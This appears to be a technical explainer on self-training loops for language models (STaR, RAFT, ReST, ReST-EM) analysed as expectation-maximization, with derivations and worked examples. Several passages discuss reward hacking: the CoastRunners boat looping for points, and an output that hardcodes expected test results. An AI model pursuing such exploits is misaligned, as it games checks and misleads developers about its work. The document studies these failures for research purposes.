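# Repeated filtering and fine-tuning as expectation-maximization: how self-training converges on reward maximization

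## The loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning

Self-training means training a model on data it has produced. In one common form, a language model writes many answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the answers that scored well. They then repeat the procedure with the new model. The training step is the same supervised learning that developers use on human-written text, and the reward affects it only through the choice of data.

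Researchers developed versions of this loop while working on robot control, mathematical reasoning, machine translation and the training of chat assistants. These versions include reward-weighted regression, STaR, RAFT, ReST and ReST-EM. They differ in details that look minor but sometimes matter a good deal. All of them fit, more or less closely, the template of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical algorithm that alternates between forming a reweighted distribution and fitting a model to it.

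### Distributions, rewards and distance

For the purposes of the loop, a language model is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible output $y$, where an output is a whole answer. The model builds that probability from its predictions of one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

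Sampling from the model means drawing outputs at random with the probabilities the model assigns to them. The temperature setting controls how varied the draws are. The base model, written $p_0$, is the model before the first round.

A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that grades a finished output. It can come from a verifier, meaning a program, person or model that decides whether an output counts as correct, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. A model's expected reward is the average reward over its samples. For a single prompt, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or divides it among several if they tie.

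The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with nonzero probability. Reweighting cannot add an output to the support, since any multiple of zero is zero. A language model technically gives every string some tiny probability, so in practice reweighting is limited to the outputs that appear in a finite number of samples.

Finally, the KL divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, here from the base model:

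$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Using natural logarithms gives the divergence in nats. It is zero when $q$ and $p_0$ are identical and infinite when $q$ gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under $p_0$. For example, a coin that always lands heads has a divergence of 0.69 nats from a fair coin. The divergence from $q$ to $p_0$ generally differs from the divergence from $p_0$ to $q$.

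### One round, step by step

Take a model that is learning to solve mathematics problems.

1. The developers choose a batch of prompts for which they can score an answer, such as problems with a known solution.
2. The current model writes several answers to each problem, usually at a temperature that makes them differ.
3. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one. For tasks without a right answer, a reward model supplies a graded score.
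4. A filter turns the scores into weights. A yes/no filter gives correct outputs the weight 1 and all others 0; other schemes keep everything and let good outputs count for more.
5. The developers fine-tune a model to make the weighted outputs more probable, by maximizing the sum of $w(y)\log p(y\mid x)$ over the samples.
6. The fine-tuned model writes the samples for the next round.

With unlimited samples and a model that fits its training data perfectly, an idealization that goes by the name of an exact round, the effect on the probabilities is a multiplication followed by a rescaling so that they again sum to one:

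$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,w(y')}$$

Step 5 leaves open which model the developers fine-tune next. They can continue training the latest version, which generated the samples, or return to the base model and train it on the latest version's outputs.

### Five versions

The oldest of the five methods comes from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted a robot arm to learn the motor commands that move its hand along a desired path, without a prior model of the arm's mechanics. A policy maps a situation to an action, and in the other four methods it is the language model. Here, the policy picks a motor command and adds random noise to it. The algorithm then fits the next policy to the commands already tried, using weighted least squares. The weights must be positive, so Peters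 and Schaal pass the reward through an exponential function, whose scale the algorithm re-estimates every round. They required this function to be strictly monotonic and assumed that this would leave the best policy unchanged. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that such a function can change which policy is best. For example, where rewards add up over many steps, one large reward can outweigh two middling ones after the transformation but not before. The correction matters less for a language model that receives one fixed score per finished output, since no strictly increasing transformation can change which output scores highest.

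Fifteen years later, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a loop of this kind to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers, without paying people to write the reasoning. It started from GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples, and a large set of questions with answers but no explanations. In each round, the model writes one rationale per question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and the filter keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer, without checking the reasoning. A question that the model gets wrong yields no training data, so the loop stalls on hard questions. STaR therefore adds a step called rationalization, which gives the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for a rationale that leads to it, and deletes the hint before training. This adds text that the model would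 seldom have written unaided, and to that extent STaR does more than reweight the model's own outputs. Each round restarts training from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, and the loop ends when performance levels off.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (April 2023) introduced *RAFT* as a way to train models on human preferences with less memory than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this, which typically holds four models in memory at once. RAFT separates sampling from training and can load one model at a time. The current model writes $K$ answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developers fine-tune the current model on the best one. Because only the ranking matters, the best answer is kept even when all $K$ are poor. Before ranking, the developers can optionally subtract a penalty from the reward, $\beta\log\big(p(y\mid x)/p_0(y\mid x)\big)$, which lowers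 the score of answers that have become much more probable than they were under the base model. Dong and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, using a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and to image generators.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, split the round into two kinds of step and applied it to machine translation. In a Grow step, the latest model translates each source sentence several times, and the new translations are added to the original training data. In an Improve step, the developers fine-tune the model on the examples that score above a threshold. They then raise the threshold and fine-tune again on the smaller set that remains, without drawing new samples. In the experiments, the thresholds rose from 0.7 to as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. They run several Improve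 steps per Grow step because sampling is the compute-intensive part. Each Improve step continues from the previous model at a lower learning rate, because language models quickly overfit small datasets. The original data stays in the mixture to keep the model from drifting, but it also has to pass the threshold.

In December of the same year, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, a simpler version of ReST for tasks with checkable answers. Its prompts were 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS, and its models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. In each round, the latest model writes many solutions to each problem, the verifier scores each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the developers fine-tune on the right ones. Rising thresholds would be pointless here because every threshold between 0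 and 1 keeps the same solutions. Singh and colleagues also left out the human-written solutions and, like Zelikman and colleagues, restarted each fine-tuning from the base model. They derive the method explicitly from EM and describe the other four methods in the same terms.

| Method | Source of the samples | What the filter keeps | Where fine-tuning starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Current policy plus random noise | Every action, weighted by transformed reward | No starting point: a formula gives the fit |
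| STaR | Latest model, one greedy answer per question, plus retries with a hint | Rationales that reach the correct answer | Base model |
| RAFT | Latest model, $K$ answers per prompt | The highest-ranked of the $K$ | Latest model |
| ReST | Latest model, plus the original data | Everything above a rising threshold | Previous fine-tuned model |
| ReST-EM | Latest model, many answers per prompt | Correct answers | Base model |

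STaR and ReST-EM return to the base model's parameters in every round, as the table's last column shows, but they train those parameters on text generated by the latest model. Restarting from the base model therefore does not by itself undo the selection that earlier rounds have built into the data.

Research on post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text, still uses loops of this type. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses STaR's bootstrapping to train both reasoning strategies and the reasoning steps themselves. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and treats it as a method that prioritizes accuracy and often greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

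### Mild selection and repetition

All five methods push a model toward higher reward, but rewards are often imperfect measures of what the developers want. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's choice differed from the human choice on about a quarter of validation pairs, though its 75.48% agreement rate was higher than that of an earlier, larger model. Under strong enough selection, the top-scoring outputs may be the ones that exploit such errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a program learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners that raised its score by repeatedly circling through the same boost and never finished the race.

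One response is to optimize less hard, which is known as mild or soft optimization. Its first formal version is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A maximizer takes the single best action, while a quantilizer draws a random action from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, which might be the actions a person would be likely to take. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was, so the expected harm that the reward fails to register is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of the top 10%, for which the expected harm is at most ten times as high. An accident that the trusted distribution causes once in a million draws would then happen at most once in a hundred thousand. The trusted distribution must actually be safe for this guarantee to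 help. Carey also proves that the guarantee vanishes if the unmeasured part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, because a decent average can then hide disasters. In his three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than reward maximizers on the true objective, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

A single exact round that keeps the top 10% of the base model's outputs produces such a quantilizer, with the base model as the trusted distribution. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a similar method, also used as RAFT's filter, which samples a generative model several times and returns the top output. The bound therefore holds after one round. But the second round filters the outputs of a model already trained on filtered outputs, and the bound is relative only to the base model.

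Writers on quantilization noticed a version of this difficulty early. MIRI's summary acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the procedure when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both remarks concern agents that act in the world, so they apply to a training loop only by analogy.

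*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generators, concludes that repeated updates tend to accumulate reward tilt unless an explicit term ties the model to its starting point. Reward tilt is the exponent $s$ in $p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,w(y)^s$, and it measures how much selection has accumulated. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that exploitation of reward errors diminished over successive iterations of training on human feedback, but the reward models also became more accurate over those iterations. In the plain loop the reward is fixed, so every round selects on the same errors. Determining whether the model stays close to the base model under that repetition requires working through the mathematics of the loop.

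### An example with three outputs

A very small case is enough to work through the question by hand. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability under the base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 |
| B | 9% | 0.8 |
| C | 1% | 1 |

The prompt could be a programming task, with the reward being the share of automatic tests a program passes. A is the ordinary attempt and passes half the tests, B passes 80%, and C passes all of them. The base model's expected reward is 0.532. A model that always answered A would be only about 0.1 nats from the base model, while one that always answered C would be 4.6 nats away and get the maximum reward.

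The simplest weighting uses the reward itself, so each round multiplies the probability of A by 0.5, of B by 0.8 and of C by 1 before rescaling. This selection is gentle because it discards nothing, and the probability of the best output, C, only doubles relative to that of the most common one, A.

C may be a correct program that the base model rarely writes, or it may be an exploit that has the expected test results written into it and computes nothing. The probabilities and rewards are the same in both cases, so the loop produces the same model.

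## Why the loop is an expectation-maximization algorithm

Multiplying the three outputs' probabilities by 0.5, 0.8 and 1 is the first half of an expectation-maximization (EM) iteration, and training the model on the result is the second. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin gave EM its general form in 1977, for statistical problems with missing data. Their formulation did not involve rewards. Applying EM to rewards requires treating success as already observed, and this assumption determines what the loop optimizes.

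### Estimating with missing data

The standard way to fit a statistical model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Finding these parameters is often easy when the data are complete but hard when some are missing.

Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random, flips it ten times, and writes down the number of heads but not which coin it was. They do this twice and record 8 heads, then 4. We want to estimate how often each coin lands heads. We could do this by counting if we knew which coin was used each time, and if we knew the biases, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each record came from each coin. We know neither, so EM starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

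Suppose the guess is that coin A lands heads 70% of the time and coin B 40%. In the E-step (E for expectation), Bayes' rule gives a 96% probability that A produced the first record and a 13% probability that it produced the second. The M-step (M for maximization) divides each record's flips between the coins in those proportions. The fraction of heads among each coin's flips is its new estimate, 75% for A and 42% for B. The two records together are about 12% more probable under the new estimates than under the guess. Both steps then repeat, starting from the new estimates.

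In general notation, $d$ is the observed data, $z$ the hidden part and $\theta$ the parameters. The quantity to maximize is

$$\log p_\theta(d)=\log\sum_z p_\theta(d,z)$$

The sum inside the logarithm makes direct maximization awkward. EM replaces the logarithm of the sum with a sum of logarithms, each weighted by the probability of its value of $z$ under the current parameters.

### Success as the observation

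Singh and colleagues bring rewards into this scheme with a variable $O$ that equals 1 if an output counts as a success and 0 otherwise. The probability of success is proportional to the weight of the output:

$$p(O=1\mid x,y)\propto w(x,y)=f(r(x,y))$$

Here $f$ is any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the reward. With $w=r$ in the three-output example, output A succeeds 50% of the time, B 80% and C always. Nobody samples these successes in practice. The success variable exists only so that we can treat high reward as the observed data. The output $y$ is the hidden variable, and EM looks for the language model parameters that make success most probable.

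The probability of success is the model's expected weight, up to a constant that does not affect the maximization and that the formulas below omit:

$$\log p_\theta(O=1\mid x)=\log\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. The next step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 4, the logarithm of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logarithms is 0.69. Take any distribution $q$ over outputs, multiply and divide by it inside the sum, and apply the inequality:

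$$\log\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{q(y)}\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{q(y)}$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, "evidence" being the statistical name for the log-probability of the observation. It splits into two terms:

$$L(\theta,q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log w(x,y)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

EM raises this bound by adjusting $q$ and $\theta$ in turn.

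In the E-step, the parameters stay at their current values $\theta_t$ and $q$ changes. The gap between the log expected weight and the bound equals the KL divergence from $q$ to the reweighted model, so the best choice of $q$ is the reweighted model itself:

$$q_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')}$$

This is the same multiplication and rescaling as in an exact round. Sampling from the model and then filtering or weighting the samples approximates it.

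In the M-step, $q$ stays fixed and the parameters change. Only one part of the bound depends on them, so the M-step maximizes

$$\sum_y q_{t+1}(y\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

That is weighted maximum likelihood, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the samples that survived the filter.

### Why a round never lowers the objective

Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected weight. After the E-step, the bound touches $\log J(\theta_t)$ exactly. The M-step can only raise the bound, and the bound never exceeds the true value:

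$$\log J(\theta_t)=L(\theta_t,q_{t+1})\le L(\theta_{t+1},q_{t+1})\le \log J(\theta_{t+1})$$

The three-output example shows each step, with $w=r$ and the base model as the first choice of $q$.

| Stage | Lower bound | Log of the expected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with $q$ equal to the base model | −0.644 | −0.631 |
| After the E-step | −0.631 | −0.631 |
| After the M-step | −0.617 | −0.598 |

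The E-step closes the gap between the bound and the objective without changing the model. The M-step then raises the bound by 0.014, and the objective rises by more than that because the bound is no longer tight for the new model. The expected reward rises from 0.532 to 0.550.

The argument only requires the M-step to raise the bound above its value at the old parameters, not to maximize it, so a few passes of fine-tuning can be enough. If fine-tuning restarts from the base parameters, the resulting model must still fit the filtered samples at least as well as the model that generated them. The argument also assumes the true expectations. With a finite batch of samples, the fine-tuning loss can improve while the expected weight falls.

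### What the objective leaves out

The expected weight $J(\theta)$ is an average, so a model that can represent any distribution maximizes it by putting all its probability on the outputs with the highest weight. In the example, that means always answering C.

The base model supplies the starting parameters for the first round but does not appear in $J$, so the objective has no term that rewards staying near it.

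The KL divergence in the lower bound is measured from $q$ to the model the M-step is fitting, so it does not penalize distance from the base model $p_0$. An unrestricted model brings the divergence to zero in every M-step by becoming equal to $q$, and the next E-step builds a new $q$ from the new model. RAFT's optional penalty, by contrast, compares the current model with a fixed base model and grows as training moves away from it.

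A single E-step on the base model is Bayesian conditioning, with $p_0$ as the prior, $O=1$ as the evidence, and the reweighted distribution as the posterior. Someone who had really observed $O=1$ would stop there, since conditioning on the same observation again would count it twice. EM treats the prior as unknown, so the M-step makes the posterior the new prior, and the next E-step conditions it on $O=1$ again. Methods that keep the first posterior as a fixed target avoid the double counting but no longer run EM on this objective.

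Reducing the differences between the weights therefore doesn't change which output maximizes $J$. Weights of 1, 1.01 and 1.02 for A, B and C put the maximum at C, just as weights of 0, 0 and 1 do, but each round's improvement is smaller. A yes/no filter gives every passing output the same weight, so any mixture of passing outputs maximizes $J$, and so does a single memorized answer that passes. None of this shows that the rounds reach a maximum, which requires a convergence theorem.

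### From relative payoffs to language models

The link between EM and reinforcement learning predates all five methods. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton had proposed in 1989 for static problems, where a choice earns a payoff but does not lead to further choices. The procedure does not follow the gradient of the reward, and it can change the parameters by a large amount in one step. Gradient methods guarantee improvement only for sufficiently small steps, so their guarantee does not cover such large changes. Dayan and Hinton mapped the procedure onto a form of EM and so identified circumstances in which it is guaranteed to increase the mean return.

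Štrupl and colleagues describe the update in reward-weighted regression as setting each action's new probability to the fraction of the policy's total return that came from that action. In the three-output example, A contributes 0.45 to the base model's expected reward of 0.532, so its new probability is 85%. These fractions make sense as probabilities only if no reward is negative.

Peters and Schaal needed the method for a robot whose rewards had no lower limit, so adding a constant could not make them all positive. Their exponential weight, $\tau e^{-\tau r}$, gets smaller as $r$ grows, so it favours good actions only if $r$ is a positive cost, such as the distance from the desired movement. A second M-step in their version of EM re-estimates the scale $\tau$ as 1 divided by the weighted average cost. As the policy improves and costs shrink, $\tau$ grows, and selection becomes sharper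 because the same difference in cost leads to a larger difference in weight. In a toy problem with one state variable and one action variable, this adaptation made convergence four times as fast and helped avoid local minima. Because $\tau$ changes along with the policy, the guarantee covers the bound as a joint function of both rather than the expected reward alone.

For language models, Singh and colleagues locate the difference between EM and standard reinforcement learning in the sampling. Standard methods keep drawing new samples from the policy as it changes. An M-step trains on samples from the previous round's model until the round is over, so developers can separate generating text from updating parameters, which is convenient when the model is very large. The two approaches start in the same direction. With $w=r$, the M-step loss over all prompts is

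$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[r(x,y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

and its gradient at $\theta=\theta_t$ equals the gradient of the average reward. A round with a single small training step is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step, and longer rounds go further on the same data.

### Which weight each method uses

The choice of $f$ accounts for much of the variety among the methods.

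| Weight | Method | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | EM with non-negative rewards | Directly |
| An exponential of the reward | Reward-weighted regression | Directly for a fixed scale; Peters and Schaal also re-estimate the scale |
| 1 if correct, 0 if not | ReST-EM, STaR | Directly, apart from STaR's greedy decoding and hints |
| 1 above a threshold, 0 below | ReST | Directly for one threshold; each new threshold sets a new objective |
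| 1 for the best of $K$ samples | RAFT | Loosely, since the weight depends on the other samples |

When the reward itself is the weight, adding a constant to every reward changes the relative weights. In the example, C has twice the weight of A. Adding 10 to every reward would make C's weight only 5% greater than A's, though the ranking would stay the same. Štrupl and colleagues warn that such shifts can slow convergence, and they credit Dayan and Hinton with the same observation. Exponential weights are sensitive to multiplication instead. Adding a constant has no effect, because the resulting factor cancels in the rescaling, but multiplying the rewards by 10 raises C's weight from 1.65 times A's to 148 times.

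ReST's rising threshold changes the objective within a round. When the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.99, EM switches from maximizing the probability of scoring above 0.7 to maximizing the probability of scoring above 0.99, and improving one does not guarantee improving the other. With RAFT, an output with a reward of 0.8 has weight 1 in a weak batch and 0 in a strong one, so no fixed function $f$ describes the filter unless the rewards are only 0 and 1.

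Several related methods differ in how they approximate the E-step. According to Singh and colleagues, Expert Iteration (2017) fits the same template but uses tree search instead of plain sampling, so the M-step imitates better outputs than the model would have produced on its own. Another variant works without known answers by keeping the answer that most samples agree on. TRICE samples rationales with Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each possible rationale roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

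### The rationale as a hidden variable

STaR fits EM in a more literal way, because its training data really do have a missing part, the reasoning. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, write the question as $x$, the rationale as $z$ and the correct answer as $y^\star$, and maximize the probability of the correct answer summed over all the rationales that could lead to it:

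$$\log p_\theta(y^\star\mid x)=\log\sum_z p_\theta(z,y^\star\mid x)$$

The E-step finds the probability of each rationale given the question and the correct answer. We can sample from exactly that distribution by generating a rationale and an answer together and keeping the pair only if the answer is correct. So the yes/no filter carries out the E-step, and fine-tuning on the pairs that pass carries out the M-step. Zelikman and colleagues had justified STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient, and Lee and colleagues argue that earlier work had left the link to EM informal.

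Filtering is wasteful when the model seldom gets a question right, so Lee and colleagues compared three ways to obtain the rationales:

- Rejection sampling tries a question up to $M$ times and stops at the first correct answer. They tested $M=1$ and $M=5$.
- STaR sampling tries once and falls back on STaR's hint if that fails.
- Prompt posterior sampling gives the hint from the start and keeps the rationale if the model then reaches the correct answer.

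They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions from ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA. The training and test sets for each benchmark had 2,000 questions. Each run lasted five rounds, with one pass over the accepted data in each, and accuracy levelled off by the end. Every round continued from the latest parameters, whereas the original STaR returns to the base model. The experiment therefore compares sampling schemes rather than complete methods.

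Prompt posterior sampling reached the highest test accuracy with both models. STaR sampling always kept more examples, so more training data cannot explain the lead. The rationales from prompt posterior sampling were generally shorter.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that the loop works well because it follows EM closely. Given enough attempts, rejection sampling performs the E-step exactly. A model that sees the answer in advance samples rationales from a different distribution, and Lee and colleagues do not reweight them to correct for this. Their best scheme therefore follows EM less closely than the ones it beat. However, the evidence comes from only two small models and one question format. It is also in tension with preliminary tests by Singh and colleagues, in which such hints produced many more correct answers with faulty reasoning.

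### Many prompts at once

The derivation so far covers one prompt, but a training set has thousands. Two natural objectives for the whole set are the sum of each prompt's log-probability of success and the average reward over all prompts. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward.

If a model could treat every prompt separately, the best distribution for each prompt would maximize both the average success rate and the sum of the logarithms of the success rates. A real model shares its parameters among prompts, so improving on one prompt sometimes means doing worse on another, and the two objectives can then rank models differently. Suppose one version of a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while another solves them 50% and 40% of the time. The first has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. The second has the higher sum of logarithms,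 −1.6 against −2.4, because the logarithm heavily penalizes a success rate near zero.

A loop's objective depends on whether the weights on each prompt's samples are rescaled to add up to one. The E-step for a single prompt includes this rescaling, which gives every prompt the same total influence. Singh and colleagues derive the method using the logarithm of the average reward for a single prompt, but their training loss leaves out the rescaling. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time then supplies nine times as many examples as one that it solves 10% of the time. The result is still EM, but applied to the logarithm of the average reward over the whole training set.

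Rejection sampling shifts from one of the two objectives to the other as the number of attempts grows. A question that the model solves 10% of the time enters the training set 10% of the time with one attempt and 41% of the time with five. With no limit on attempts, every question the model can solve at all contributes one example.

Lee and colleagues also offer a bound on the average reward itself, but the inequality in their paper has lost some terms. Its left side is an expected reward of 0 or 1, which cannot be negative, and its right side is an average of log-probabilities, which cannot be positive. It therefore holds for any model whatever. Since any positive number $u$ is at least $1+\log u$, the informative version is

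$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r]\ge\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[r\left(1+\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}\right)\right]$$

with equality when $q=p_\theta$. Maximizing its right side over $\theta$, with $q$ as the previous model, gives the same M-step without rescaling and confirms that this version of the loop raises the average reward.

### Transformed and noisy rewards

A strictly increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change which choice is best for a single prompt with fixed scores, but it can when the scores are noisy. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first always earns a reward of 1. The second earns 2 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages only 2/3 and is the worse action. Replacing each reward $r$ with $3^r$ gives the first action 3 every time, and the second 9 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. The second action now averages 3.67, so it becomes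 the optimal choice even though its original average reward is lower.

When rewards are random, a weight that strictly increases with reward, as Peters and Schaal assumed, is not enough to ensure that the loop maximizes expected reward. An exponential weight, for example, favours the more variable of two actions with the same average reward. The same problem arises with a language model if a grader scores the same answer differently on different occasions, or if the output is a series of actions in an environment that responds at random.

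Fixed scores do not fully remove the problem when one model serves many prompts. The same example works with two versions of a model in place of the two actions and three prompts in place of the random draws. The first version gets a reward of 1 on every prompt, and the second gets 2 on one prompt and 0 on the other two. The average of $3^r$ over the prompts is again 3 for the first version and 3.67 for the second, so maximizing it again selects the version with the lower average reward.

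Štrupl and colleagues avoid the issue in their convergence proof by allowing only linear transformations, which preserve the ranking of averages. The drawback is that making all the rewards positive requires knowing a lower bound on the reward.

### Models that cannot represent every distribution

Although no round lowers the objective, the rounds may not reach its highest value. Štrupl and colleagues, citing C. F. Jeff Wu's 1983 paper on the convergence of EM, note that the algorithm generally converges to a point where the gradient is zero. This may be a local optimum or a saddle point, from which the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. They prove convergence to the global optimum only for policies that can represent any distribution. With function approximation, which includes every neural network, they expect a local optimum at best.

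A bell-shaped policy like Peters and Schaal's illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the policy picks numbers around a centre that training can move, with the standard deviation fixed at 1. Numbers within half a unit of 0 earn a reward of 1, numbers within half a unit of 10 earn 2, and all others earn nothing. If the centre starts at 0, almost every rewarded sample lies near 0, so the M-step leaves the centre where it was. Moving the centre to 10 would double the expected reward, but any small step away from 0 lowers it.

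An unrestricted policy with the same starting probabilities would not get stuck. It could raise the probability of the numbers near 10 without shifting probability to the numbers in between, and each exact round would double that probability relative to the numbers near 0. The two groups would be equally probable after about 70 rounds, even though the numbers near 10 started roughly $10^{20}$ times less probable.

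Language models lie between these cases. For one prompt, a large network can come close to almost any distribution, but its parameters also have to serve every other prompt. Štrupl and colleagues point out that, under function approximation, the M-step gives more weight to errors in situations that the policy visits often and where it already earns a high return. A model with limited capacity will therefore tend to fit the prompts on which it does well and neglect the others. These restrictions can stop the loop before it reaches the reward-maximizing distribution, but they do not keep it near the base model. A local optimum can be far from $p_0$, and its location depends on the architecture and the starting parameters rather than on which outputs the developers would consider safe.

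## How far one round moves the model

The EM argument guarantees that a round does not lower the expected weight, but it leaves open how much the round raises it. For an exact round that uses the reward as the weight, the answer takes one line of algebra. Write $\mu$ for the model's expected reward before the round and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the reward over its outputs. The round multiplies each probability by $r(y)/\mu$, so the new expected reward is

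$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{r(y)}{\mu}\,r(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[r^2]}{\mu}=\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The expected reward rises by its variance divided by its mean. As a fraction of the old value, the gain is $\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

In the three-output example, the variance is 0.0096 and the mean is 0.532, so the gain is 0.018, or 3.4%, which matches the earlier rise to 0.550. A's probability falls from 90% to 84.6%, B's rises from 9% to 13.5%, and C's rises only from 1% to 1.9%. The new model is only 0.015 nats from the base model.

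A yes/no filter can move the model much further. If 10% of outputs pass, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the gain is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. An exact round therefore raises the pass rate to 100%, because only passing outputs remain in the training data. Whether one round is mild selection depends on how much the weights differ.

The formula is much older than language models. Evolutionary biologists know it as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930), with genotypes in place of outputs and fitness in place of reward. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a version for discrete generations from the more general Price equation. Without mutation, that equation gives the change in the average of any property $z$:

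$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)}{\mu}$$

So a round also changes unscored properties that correlate with the reward. If C is an exploit and $z$ marks exploits, the covariance is 0.0047. Dividing by 0.532 gives 0.9 percentage points, which is C's rise from 1% to 1.9%.

A similar result holds when people choose among a few samples. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model a user who sees $K$ images and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. They prove that one round of training on the picks raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least

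$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the model can reach. No image can become more than $K$ times as probable in a round, so a small $K$ limits the change. As $K$ grows, the round approaches an exact round with weight $e^{r}$, for which the gain is again variance over mean.

### Success conditioning as a trust-region step

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) extends the one-round formula to tasks with many steps and identifies the optimization problem that one round solves. Success conditioning trains a policy to imitate the actions it took in successful runs. Fine-tuning a language model on its correct answers is one example.

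At each state $s$, a policy $\pi_0$ chooses an action $a$. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a run passing through $s$ ends in success, and $Q(s,a)$ the same probability once the policy has taken action $a$ there. Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy:

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

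This update is the same as that of reward-weighted regression, except that it uses success probabilities instead of expected returns. Štrupl and colleagues prove that reward-weighted regression strictly increases the expected return from a state whenever $Q$ varies among the actions the policy takes there.

Russo calls the relative size of that variation the action-influence:

$$I(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

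It is zero if every action leads to success equally often, or if the policy always takes the same action.

Trust-region methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that maximize an estimate of the improvement while limiting how far the policy may move. They need the limit because the estimate assumes that the new policy will visit each state as often as the old one did. The estimate, $L(\pi)$, averages the advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ over the new policy's actions and adds up the results over the states that the old policy visits. Russo proves that $\pi_+$ exactly solves

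$$\max_\pi L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\sum_s d^+(s)\,I(s)$$

Here $d^+(s)$ is the average number of visits to $s$ in successful runs, and the chi-squared divergence at a state is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\right)^2$$

In most trust-region methods the developers choose the limit on the right-hand side, called the radius. In success conditioning, the data determine it.

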